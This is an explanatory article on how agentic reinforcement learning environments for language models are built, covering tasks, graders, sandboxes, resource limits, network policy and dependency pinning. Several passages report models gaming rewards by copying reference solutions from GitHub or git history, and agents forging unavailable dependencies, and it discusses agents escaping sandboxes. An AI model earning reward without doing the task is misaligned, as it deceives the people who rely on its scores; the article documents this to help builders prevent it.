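# Building an Agentic Reinforcement Learning Environment for Language Models: The Component Tasks

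## What an agentic reinforcement learning environment contains and what building one involves

An agentic reinforcement learning environment is software in which a language model learns to do a job by attempting it. The environment gives the model a computer to operate and a task to do on it, then scores the result. "Agentic" means that the model works in steps. It runs a command, edits a file or clicks a button, receives the result, and chooses its next action based on that result.

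Before developers trained language models in such environments, they used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to steer models toward answers that people preferred. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the environment industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, trace the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Most mathematics problems need no environment because the model only has to produce an answer, but filing an expense report requires an expense system, which someone has to build.

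To train on a single task, the model receives a written instruction and replies with an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The action takes effect on an isolated computer, and the output goes back to the model as text. The exchange continues until the model stops or its time runs out. A grader then examines the result and returns a number, called the reward, which is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

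The training system collects many rollouts of the same task, often dozens, and compares their rewards. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in the successful rollouts more likely. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, the comparison gives no information, so tasks are useful when the model solves them only some of the time.

No one shows the model a correct solution during this loop. It learns only from the reward, so training strengthens whatever behavior the grader accepts, including behavior the task's author never meant to accept. Much of the difficulty of building environments comes from this.

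*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the method with training on a fixed dataset. A dataset's difficulty doesn't change, so it may be too hard for a model to learn from or become too easy. The builders of an environment can change the mix of tasks as the model improves. They can also use it as a benchmark, or save successful rollouts as examples for another model to imitate. Training is the main use, though. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

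### The parts and their names

A *task instance*, or task for short, is one starting state together with one instruction and one grader. The *sandbox* is the isolated computer on which the agent's actions take effect. It is usually a container, a walled-off part of a larger machine with its own file system. Containers take little time or computing power to start and delete, and Docker is the common tool for making them. Each container starts from an *image*, which is a stored file system. All containers from one image begin identical, so rollouts of a task differ only in what the model did.

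The *grader*, which many papers call a "verifier", is the code that turns the result of a rollout into a reward. Sometimes it is a second language model that works through a list of criteria. A well-made coding task comes with a *reference solution* (also called a "gold patch" or "oracle"), a known correct answer that the agent never sees. The *environment* is everything the agent acts in and everything that scores it: the sandbox, tools, starting state, task instances and graders.

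The *harness* sits outside all this and is the program that connects the model to its tools, runs the attempt and calls the grader. Faults in it can corrupt training. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by the maintainers of an environment toolkit, describes an example. One of them, Sergio Paniego, was training a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the rendering program timed out or the scoring service was down, his system returned a reward of zero, as it would for a bad painting. Paniego changed it to return no score in such cases and left those attempts out of the comparison.

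People in the field use "task" and "environment" inconsistently. In the older literature on reinforcement learning, a task is a particular starting state, and the environment is everything else. Li and colleagues stay close to that tradition by defining an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a system with a state the agent cannot see in full, a set of permitted actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward. "Partially observable" suits coding work well, because the model learns about the sandbox only from what its commands print. Commercial usage instead describes the parts of the product. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from mid-2026, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, divides an environment into worlds (the documents and messages of a realistic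 company or project), apps (clones of real software) and tasks.

The loose meaning of "environment" matters most when people count environments. According to Barber and Denain, a coding environment often holds a single task, because preparing a code repository for a task is relatively cheap, whereas a clone of a spreadsheet application may support hundreds. "A thousand environments" could therefore mean a thousand bug fixes or several hundred thousand spreadsheet tasks.

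### A coding task, file by file

An invented example illustrates the parts. A Python library reads configuration files, the text files that store programs' settings. When a file lacks a final newline, the invisible character that normally ends a line, a bug makes the library drop the last line. If that line is "timeout = 30", the user's program runs with no timeout. The library's maintainers fixed the bug upstream, meaning in the library's own public repository, by changing four lines.

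To turn this into a task, a builder takes the code as it stood just before the fix and asks the agent to repair it. The library's tests then grade the result. Two *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, show whether the agent repaired the bug. Another 180 *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, catch a repair that breaks something else. The agent earns a reward of 1 if all 182 pass and 0 otherwise.

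Such a task is a small directory on disk. Harbor's *Overview*, part of the documentation for a task format that several research projects adopted in 2026, describes the layout below.

| File or folder | What it holds | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| instruction.md | The request to the agent | A description of the missing last line |
| environment/ | Usually a Dockerfile, the recipe for building the image | Python, the library before the fix, the packages it needs |
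| solution/solve.sh | A script that carries out the reference solution | The four-line fix |
| tests/test.sh | A script that grades the result and records the reward | The 182 tests |
| task.toml | Settings, including resource limits | Caps on time, memory and disk |

The resource limits keep a rollout from running indefinitely or taking resources that other rollouts need. The sample settings in Harbor's *Task Structure*, which are for a trivial demonstration, allow one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory, 10,240 megabytes of disk and 120 seconds for the agent, with internet access enabled. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robot-control tasks in the same format, sets time limits from 30 minutes to four hours.

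Harbor keeps the solution and tests in separate folders so that each can be added to the container only when needed. Its harness copies in the tests at run time, so the image need not contain them, and adds the solution only when the Oracle agent runs it in place of a model to check that the task works. Harbor makes the reference solution optional, but a builder who omits it loses that check. *Embodied First Exam* goes further and runs the grader in a second container that the agent never sees. It also fixes the version of every base image, the ready-made file system on which a task's own image builds, so that each run uses the same software.

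The instruction can change the difficulty of a task more than the code does, even though it looks like the easiest of the five parts to write. *Embodied First Exam* includes in it every convention the agent could not work out alone, including units and coordinate frames. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment by the data company Turing, agents succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the instruction gave explicit calendar identifiers and roughly 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language. Both wordings are valid, but they test different abilities, so the author has to know which ability the task is meant to test.

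### The work in order

The builder first sets up the sandbox, an isolated machine with the tools the agent may use and the limits it must respect. Next, the builder installs the dependencies, the outside packages that the code needs, and pins them, fixing the exact version of each so that later builds give the same result. This produces an image in which the library and its tests can run. The builder then uses the image to produce task instances, each with a starting state, an instruction and a reference solution. The grader comes after the task instances because it has to separate correct results from incorrect ones given each instance's starting state.

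A task that has all its files may still be broken, so builders run tests to see whether the reference solution passes, whether an untouched sandbox fails, and how often a real model succeeds. They then use the rollouts from those runs to find and close ways of earning the reward without doing the task. Finally, they audit and repair the finished set of tasks. This work continues after release because errors surface in use and outside services and packages change.

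*FACET* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks automatically, follows much the same order. It starts from a specification of the task, builds the image, starts a temporary container and records what is actually in it. It then uses that record to write the instruction, reference solution and grader. This guards against a common mismatch where the instruction mentions a file that the build never created. Next, *FACET* runs the grader alone in a clean container and requires a reward of 0. In another clean container, it runs the reference solution and then the grader, and requires a reward of 1. If either check fails, the system assigns the fault to the instruction, environment, solution or grader, repairs that part and repeats the whole validation, for at most five rounds.

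The sequence is a loop, and many candidate tasks are discarded along the way. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, an automated collection of Python tasks, began with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub. After filtering and test runs, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than one in twenty.

### Who builds environments, and at what price

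Model developers build some environments themselves to avoid paying a vendor's margin and to keep their training priorities secret. For subjects such as AI research, they also already employ the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house. Companies that sell software, such as a sales database, sometimes take part too because they know their product's quirks best.

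Specialist startups also build many of the environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such startups in January 2026 and believed that Anthropic alone was working with more than a dozen. Nearly all were at the earliest funding stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They compete with older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to supply human-labelled data and can staff a large project quickly. The two groups have begun to merge. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, one of the startups on Kourabi and Patel's list (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Another, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million the same month (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026).

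Within a project, software engineers generally build the environment, while people from the relevant trade write the tasks, such as lawyers for law and accountants for tax. Foody holds that people remain hardest to replace in task writing. He says a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes gets perhaps half of them right, which is too much noise for training. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Mercor sells expert labour, 2.5 million hours of it in a single quarter by his account. But he makes an exception for some coding work, which fits with *FACET* and SWE-rebench, where running the tests provides a check that does not depend on the model's judgment of its own work.

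Prices vary widely. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people at startups and laboratories and received written answers from nine more, and several said that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software engineering task costs $20,000. Kourabi and Patel report that cloned websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds. One interviewee said that a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

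Foody's more recent figures are wider at both ends, from $50 to $10,000 per task. He attributes the middle of the range to labour, since ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour comes to $1,500 before any margin. He also says that some laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and gives $2,000 as an example price. At that price, 50,000 tasks a month would bring in $1.2 billion a year from one customer, more than half of the roughly $2 billion in annualised revenue that his host ascribed to Mercor, so tasks bought in bulk are probably cheaper.

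The buyer of a task must also pay for the computing to train on it. Barber and Denain cite $2,400 per task as an estimate of current spending on this computing, but the figure comes from a forecast. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a rollout to reach about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of Grok 4 in August 2025, each rollout would cost $7.50. A training run with 64 rollouts per task would cost $480 per task, and five runs over the task's lifetime would cost $2,400. With the 100,000-token rollouts they were seeing at the time, the lifetime total would have been $480.

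They concluded that laboratories should pay thousands of dollars for a task, since training on a cheap, poor one wastes computing. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. A model's public price is also an upper estimate of what its developer pays, because it includes the developer's profit. Still, the one actual run for which Sequoia Capital gives numbers had a similar cost per task. Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing to train the open-weight model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks, or about $280 per task for a single run.

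### What builders rank first

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently put robustness to *reward hacking* above other qualities. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by looking the answer up or by reading the fix out of later versions of the code left in the repository. One interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked," and a founder added that getting there takes many iterations. Barber and Denain do not report how many of the 18 interviewees put robustness first, and vendors have an interest in describing their work as hard. But researchers who use the tasks said the same as the founders who sell them, and a buyer gains nothing by exaggerating the problem.

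The next challenge was keeping quality up while producing more. Interviewees did not find it especially hard to recruit experts, but supervising them was harder. They had to keep contractors motivated, make sure they had not simply handed the work to a language model, and check what they delivered. One founder said this was what limited the company's revenue.

Foody uses "quality" to mean both realism and accurate grading. A grader may score every rollout correctly even if the application behaves nothing like the real one. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about this problem, describing a large stock of useless environments built on buggy, hastily generated copies of websites. Li and colleagues found established frameworks for checking whether an environment is correct, but little research on measuring its realism or the diversity and complexity of its tasks.

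## Building the sandbox

A sandbox has to give every rollout the same starting state and keep rollouts from affecting one another. It must contain an agent that can run any command, including a destructive one issued by mistake. It must also start quickly, because one training job may request tens of thousands of copies at once. These requirements conflict because stronger isolation takes more memory, and the fastest way to provide a sandbox is often to reuse one that an earlier rollout has altered.

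### The image and what goes into it

The builder starts from a base image, usually a small Linux system with the right programming language, and adds the code, packages and tools. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes images that hold a repository at a fixed commit (a saved state of the code) with every dependency already installed, so a rollout needs no setup.

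To get the same image every time, the builder should refer to it by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. A tag, such as "python:3.12", is less reliable because its owner can move it to a different image. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a service that Amazon built to supply sandboxes for training. They used digests throughout so that rollouts and grading ran on the same image. Package versions need similar care, which the next section covers.

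A coding agent needs few tools. Microsoft AI gave its model one for running shell commands and one for editing a file by replacing an exact piece of text. A less obvious choice is whether the shell keeps its state between commands. Microsoft's shell tool opens a new shell for each command, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next, and Microsoft warns the model about this in the tool's description. Amazon's keeps one shell open for the whole rollout, along with any programs running in the background.

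Tools that work on one image may fail on another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used benchmark of tasks from real code repositories. Two of the agent programs they tried would not install on some older images until they added system packages. With the same two programs, the agent and the grader used different versions of Node, which runs JavaScript. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component for its own version and the grader then crashed, so the trial counted as a failure.

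Many builders run the agent as root, the administrator account, because installing software often requires it. But an agent running as root can also alter programs that the grader relies on, which is one reason to grade in a fresh container. Harbor lets a task's author run the agent as an ordinary user instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes evaluation software called Hawk, whose strict setting lets the agent run as root but removes most of root's privileges.

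An agent with root access can read every file in the image, so the builder has to leave out the reference solution, the hidden tests and any later version of the code in the git history. Microsoft AI adds the hidden tests only at grading time. Such files are easy to leave in by mistake. Dan and colleagues fixed leaked test files, among other faults, in a first round of repairs to 40 images.

Passwords and access keys also have to stay out of the sandbox. METR keeps the credentials for calling the model outside the agent's environment. Amazon's containers have no credentials for the cluster, and its firewall blocks the internal address where a cloud machine can get keys. Building images requires the same caution, since a build recipe from a stranger's repository is untrusted code. Microsoft AI runs these recipes on machines that have no keys to its data storage or internal services.

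### Limits on processor, memory, disk and time

Resource limits protect other rollouts, but they also change what a task tests. Container systems let you set a memory reservation, which is the amount set aside in advance, and a ceiling, above which the system kills the container.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on this. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with both the reservation and the ceiling set to each task's recommended figure. A momentary peak in memory use was enough to kill a container, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

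Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limits. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score stayed within noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4. The total difference in score between strict enforcement and no limits was 6 points, which is often larger than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

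The later gains came from approaches that had been impossible under tighter limits. On a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which fits within the limits. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of bug fixes, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

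Anthropic advises setting the reservation and ceiling separately, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended figure met this standard. Harbor's *Managing Resources* describes a simpler scheme. Each task has one memory figure, which whoever launches the run can apply as a reservation, a ceiling or both. Applying it as both recreates the strict setup that caused Anthropic's crashes.

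Anthropic measured scores rather than the results of training. But if a killed container earns a reward of 0, training will discourage whatever the model was doing, so tight limits should favour lean programs and loose limits should tolerate heavy installations. An environment's author can reasonably want either. *INTELLECT-3*, a 2025 report by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues on a model from the company Prime Intellect, describes excluding a rollout from training whenever its sandbox failed, much as Paniego did when his rendering program timed out. If that rule also covers containers killed for using too much memory, training never penalises the model for wasting it.

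Software inside the container can also try to use more resources than the container has. In SWE-Bench Pro, a tool that runs Python tests in parallel started up to 128 workers on small test files and crashed, probably because it counted the host machine's processors instead of the container's share. Dan and colleagues capped the number of workers at four. They also found tasks whose grader ran out of memory because it ran all of a repository's Go tests when it needed only those for one package.

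One evaluation allowed 3,000 seconds per task, stopped the agent at 2,940 and graded whatever code it had written. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those passed, so failing every unfinished run would have rejected all 65.

### Containers, filtered kernels and microVMs

Isolation methods differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls programs' access to files, memory and network connections. Ordinary containers have separate files and processes but share the host machine's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let code in one container reach the host and every other rollout on it.

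gVisor, a program from Google, puts a filter in between. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests itself, so fewer reach the real one. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a kernel of its own, running on simulated hardware. Firecracker and Kata Containers are common ways to run them.

DeepSeek runs both containers and microVMs on the same cluster. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one machine holds up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, and that microVMs start more slowly than containers.

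| Method | Isolation | Reported start time and density | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Shared kernel | Median 2.2 seconds for a single sandbox (Yan and colleagues); up to 3,200 per machine (Huang and colleagues) | A kernel flaw exposes the host and other rollouts |
| Container with gVisor | Substitute kernel between the container and the host | Under 10 seconds at any load; target of 256 per machine (Senghaas and colleagues) | Some Linux software fails or behaves differently |
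| MicroVM | Own kernel | Slower than a container; up to 800 per machine (Huang and colleagues) | More memory; needs suitable hardware |

The start times come from different clusters under different loads, so they don't show which method starts fastest. The two DeepSeek densities are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that a microVM takes up about four times as much of a machine as a container.

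gVisor looks like a good compromise, but compatibility is a problem. The team behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only gVisor at first. As they added more complex tasks, including ones with several connected containers, a growing number hit missing Linux features and subtle bugs, and the team moved those tasks to Kata microVMs. In an environment such bugs are worse than an inconvenience, because a correct solution that fails on a quirk of the sandbox earns a reward of 0.

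Amazon stayed with ordinary containers because a microVM on its cloud needs either a whole physical machine or support for running one virtual machine inside another, and because gVisor only partly supports the firewall that Amazon's sandboxes use. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's code runs as root on a shared kernel, with no filter on which kernel functions it can call. They don't claim to protect against a malicious program on the same machine.

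Other teams have gone further toward either strong isolation or low storage use. *InfiX-V1* (2026) gives every task its own microVM. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with basic Linux features that give each task a private view of the file system. It needs only about 100 megabytes of storage per environment, but separating files does little to contain a hostile program.

DeepSeek chooses the isolation method by task, using containers for software engineering, microVMs for security tasks and for operating a desktop, and full virtual machines for Android. Containers seem right for ordinary bug fixes on a company's own cluster, since the agent has little reason to attack the kernel and four times the density is a large saving. They are a worse fit for tasks that teach a model to break into systems, because those tasks reward the same skill the model would use to escape the sandbox.

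### Running and deleting thousands of sandboxes

Demand for sandboxes comes in bursts. One group of Amazon's training runs averaged 1.8 new sandboxes a second, but when two runs started together, requests reached 132 in one second. At DeepSeek, one job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

| System | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, 2025 (Senghaas and colleagues) | More than 4,000 sandboxes at once for one coding environment; over 20,000 stored images |
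| Amazon, October 2026 (Yan and colleagues) | 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, for 122 training runs; peak of 11,858 at once |
| DeepSeek, September 2026 (Huang and colleagues) | About 3 million a day on some 160 machines; peak of about 380,000 at once and over 5,000 new ones a second |

Amazon also tested a burst of 10,000 requests. Half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all of them after 308.

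With thousands of sandboxes, delays often come from shared services rather than from the sandboxes. Prime Intellect first sent each command through Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many machines. Kubernetes records every request in a central database, and at this scale a command that should have taken milliseconds took up to 2.5 seconds. The team fixed this by sending commands straight to the sandboxes.

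Moving images to machines is another bottleneck. DeepSeek's machines fetch parts of an image only when a program reads them. When Huang and colleagues made the machines download whole images first, a test workload took 1.7 times as long. Prime Intellect also starts sandboxes before the full image has arrived, and it keeps a pool of sandboxes ready for common images. Amazon chose not to load images in parts because that would have required extra software on every machine. Its runs used only 24 to 88 images each and reused them much more than DeepSeek's tasks do, so copies saved on local disks served most requests.

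A sandbox is idle most of the time while the model generates its next action. In the runs Amazon sampled, it was idle 74% to 91% of the time. DeepSeek and Prime Intellect therefore allocate more processor time than their machines have. Amazon reserves the full amount for each sandbox, and memory then becomes the constraint. One of its machine types has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. Overcommitting is cheaper, but if many sandboxes become busy at once, tests slow down and some may time out, which adds the kind of noise Anthropic measured.

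The cleanest way to reset a sandbox is to delete it and create a new one, as Microsoft AI does for each task. Reusing a container saves start-up time, but the usual git commands for undoing changes restore only the repository. They leave behind installed packages, background programs and files in the home folder. Amazon allows reuse only for grading. Its software records the initial state of everything graders had been observed changing, restores that state after each use, and deletes the container if it can't. It also retires a container after eight uses, or sooner if a grading result from it conflicts with an earlier one.

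Deletion can fail too. If the training program stops waiting for a slow request, the cluster may still finish creating the sandbox, leaving no program responsible for deleting it. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the final clean-up. Amazon now makes the component that creates a sandbox responsible for deleting it, even after the requester has gone. DeepSeek gives every sandbox a time limit, and a sample request in its report stops the sandbox after 300 idle seconds. Too short a limit would delete sandboxes whose model is slow to respond.

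### Network access in each phase

A builder can set network access separately for the setup, the agent's work and the grading. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes three modes for each stage: open, closed, or open only to a list of approved addresses. A builder might leave the network open while the agent program installs itself, then block everything except the model's address. If the hosting service can't enforce the chosen mode, Harbor won't run the task.

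Setup usually needs network access to download packages. The case for blocking access while the agent works is strongest for tasks taken from public repositories, because their solutions are online. When Dan and colleagues ran SWE-Bench Pro with the network open, a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

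So the model could solve about two-thirds of those tasks without copying. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a similar pattern with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. An auditing agent judged that in 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the git history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, much less than if the model had failed every task where it had retrieved the fix. Because Cursor made both changes at once, the drop can't be attributed to the network restriction alone. For training, the share of copied solutions matters more than the fall in score, because every copied solution that earns a reward teaches the model to look answers up.

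A closed network also makes rollouts more repeatable. Microsoft AI closes it by default so that rate limits and brief outages at external services don't affect rewards.

The main argument against closing the network is that real programmers use the web, and an agent trained offline gets no practice at reading documentation or choosing a package. Some tasks also break. Amazon ran the reference solutions for 500 SWE-bench tasks, and 11 got a different verdict when it blocked outgoing traffic. Agents may also respond badly to missing packages. With the network closed, some agents in SWE-Bench Pro forged a dependency they couldn't download. Dan and colleagues edited five instructions to state facts about the environment, such as the lack of a network, so the agent at least doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

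The usual compromise is to allow access only to approved addresses. Microsoft AI sends permitted traffic through servers that keep copies of earlier downloads, and DeepSeek's sample request allows Python's public package index but blocks JavaScript's. However, a package index can also contain the answer. If the task is to fix a bug in a published library, the agent may be able to download the next release with the fix included.

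Blocking the sandbox's own connections doesn't stop web searches that run on the model provider's servers. Dan and colleagues switched off such tools separately.

Keeping the network closed during grading is safer if the tests can run offline, because they execute code that the agent wrote. SWE-Bench Pro V2 reopens the network for grading because 32 of its tasks download dependencies during testing. Installing those packages in the image would make network access unnecessary.

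Agents in sandboxes that were meant to be offline reached the web in 2026, so the builder should test the block from inside. When Amazon checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access, all six could reach the internet, because the component that created them had never installed the firewall rules. The builder should also test incoming connections. In another test, an unrelated container on the cluster could run commands inside Amazon's sandboxes, and could have changed the files that determine a reward. Amazon now requires a separate access token for each sandbox. The firewall rules for both directions raise the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

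### Settings for the configuration-file task

The invented task from the previous section, where a library drops the last line of a configuration file, needs only a small sandbox. Suppose its 182 tests use at most 300 megabytes of memory and finish in 20 seconds.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A small Python image fixed by digest, with the library before the fix and its packages | Every rollout starts from the same files |
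| Left out | The four-line fix, the two fail-to-pass tests, later git history, all access keys | The agent could read any of them |
| User | An ordinary account that owns the repository folder | The packages are already installed, so the agent doesn't need root |
| Isolation | Ordinary container | The task gives no practice in attacking systems |
| Processor and disk | Two processors, 5 gigabytes | Enough for the tests and some temporary files |
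| Memory | 1 gigabyte reserved, ceiling of 3 | Room for a brief peak without inviting heavy installations |
| Time | 30 minutes for the agent, then grade whatever is there; 5 minutes for grading | A correct fix counts even if the agent is still checking it |
| Network | Open while building the image, closed for the agent and for grading | The fixed library is on GitHub and the package index |
| Disposal | Delete after each rollout | The next rollout can't inherit any changes |

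The network can be fully closed here because the harness runs outside the sandbox and calls the model from there. If the agent program ran inside the container, the builder would have to allow connections only to the model's address.

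## Installing and pinning dependencies

The settings for the configuration-file task require an image in which the library and its packages already work. Building that image can be the slowest part of the job. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 3,005 coding tasks automatically in *MEnvAgent* and name this step as their main bottleneck. The builder has to recreate the software around a commit that may be years old, and most of that software has since changed. If a dependency breaks even one of the 180 pass-to-pass tests, every rollout scores 0, including those with a correct fix.

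### Why old code stops running

Most projects state their requirements loosely, for example as "version 1.2 or any later 1.x". The package manager, the program that downloads and sets up packages, then installs the newest release that fits. The same project therefore gets different package versions from year to year, even if its own code never changes.

In *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested 3,660 old releases of PHP projects, most of them from 2020. They installed each release twice, first with the newest packages its requirements allowed and then with only the packages that existed on its release date. With the newest packages, 47.8% of the releases passed their own tests, compared with 54.9% with the older ones. 349 releases passed only with the older packages, while 88 passed only with the newer ones. All 349 also installed successfully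 with the newer packages, so a builder who checked only for installation errors would have missed the problem.

The package manager itself can be too new. Composer 2, the current package manager for PHP, rejects some plugins written for Composer 1. With date-limited packages, another 157 releases passed only after the researchers switched to Composer 1. Of these, 148 used such plugins.

Projects also have indirect dependencies, which are the packages that their direct dependencies need. *Implicit, Yet Impactful* (2026), a study of Java projects, points out that upgrading a direct dependency can change the versions of indirect ones without anyone choosing the new versions.

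Sometimes an old package is no longer available. Among the PHP projects that had recorded their exact dependency versions, 61 needed a package or version missing from the copy of the package index that Mahmud and colleagues saved in September 2026.

Finally, many projects don't list the system libraries they use. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes projects that list their language-level packages but omit a system library, and precompiled packages that need a newer version of glibc, the basic C library on Linux, than the base image has. Even when the error message includes the missing library's name, the package that supplies it may have different names on different Linux distributions.

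### From the repository to a build file

The builder first looks for clues about versions in the README, the manifests (files such as requirements.txt that list packages) and the continuous-integration files, which specify how a project's server tests each change. The continuous-integration files are especially useful because they contain commands meant to work on a clean machine. *AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads these files with fixed rules to find the language, version limits, package manager and test command. The system then calls a language model once to write a first Dockerfile.

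The builder next chooses a cutoff date, normally the date of the commit, then picks a language version that the project supported at the time and hides all package releases after that date. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) does this for Python with pypi-timemachine, a program that sits between the package manager and the public index and filters releases by date. The package manager runs as usual but installs the versions it would have installed on that day.

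Installation then goes from the bottom up: system packages, the language, the project's packages and the test tools. If the network will be closed later, everything the tests need has to be installed now. The instructions to the environment-building model in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) require this. They also list the files that the task will change, to show which part of the repository has to work.

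Running the project's existing tests shows whether the installation is usable. AgentBug-Smith runs a sample of about 20 and responds only to errors such as a missing package, ignoring failed assertions, where a test ran but got the wrong answer. This keeps repair fast, but it is too weak as a final check. If 11 of 180 tests are broken, a random sample of 20 misses all of them about a quarter of the time, and those it includes could still be ignored as failed assertions. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of package upgrades, is stricter and accepts a version only if fewer than 0.25% of its tests fail, which allows no failures in a suite of 180.

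Diagnosis is hard because an error can appear long after the mistake that caused it. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent setting up DataHub, a large project with a web interface. The agent's seventh command successfully installed Node 17, which comes with a security library that no longer supports an old hashing method the project's build tool needs. The failure appeared only at the fourteenth command.

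Undoing the last command would leave the wrong Node in place. Starting again would fix that, but would also discard the steps that had worked. HerAgent, a setup system, groups commands into blocks, such as "install the language", and saves a copy of the container after each block that passes a check. It can then return to the copy made before the faulty block.

Once the tests pass, the builder writes the successful commands into a build file, usually a Dockerfile, and runs it from a clean start. Without this run, a setup might work only because of something left over from a long repair session, such as a cached package or a setting typed by hand. HerAgent rejects any setup that fails the clean run.

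The clean run should also match how the harness will use the image. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, the harness places a fresh copy of the repository over the working folder before testing, so any packages the build installed inside that folder disappear.

### Four ways to pin

Pinning can mean fixing a few version numbers or saving a whole file system, and each method leaves something free to change.

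| Method | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | The packages the builder names | Indirect dependencies, system libraries, the language |
| Lock file | Every package the package manager chose, including indirect ones | System libraries, the language, whether the packages remain available |
| Date | The set of releases the package manager can choose from | Deleted packages, and anything outside that index |
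| Stored image | Every file, including system libraries | Live services, the clock, the host's kernel and hardware |

An exact version number is the simplest pin, but the builder should check which version was installed as well as which one is listed in the dependency file. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) loosens exact pins to "this version or later" to test whether a project's checks detect the change. The package manager may still install the same version, so the test also compares the installed packages before and after.

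A lock file is the package manager's record of every version it chose. It is the best evidence of which versions the developers had, but 82.9% of the old PHP releases with a manifest lacked one. Where one exists, the builder should take it from the task's own commit and make sure the agent doing the installation uses it. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup tool that ran into a conflict in a locked list of packages. After repeating similar commands, the tool switched to an installer that ignored the lock, and the newer versions caused further errors.

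Without a lock file, a project's release date is a good guide to which package versions to install. Mahmud and colleagues tested this on PHP projects with reliable lock files by hiding the files and trying to recover the locked versions. Limiting packages to versions available by the release date recovered 80.7% of them on average, against 13.5% for choosing the newest allowed versions. Choosing the oldest allowed versions recovered only 22.6%, so preferring old versions doesn't work either. Nearly all the remaining errors under the date limit were versions slightly too new, because developers had often written the lock file some time before the release.

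A stored image pins the most and is the right final form for training, but the builder still needs the build file and the lock file to repair the image or adapt it to another commit. Even a working build file may fail on a later commit, for example if the project has renamed the file that lists its dependencies. *Taming the Drift* (2026) reports that a rule-based repair tool fixed only 9.34% of such failures in one collection.

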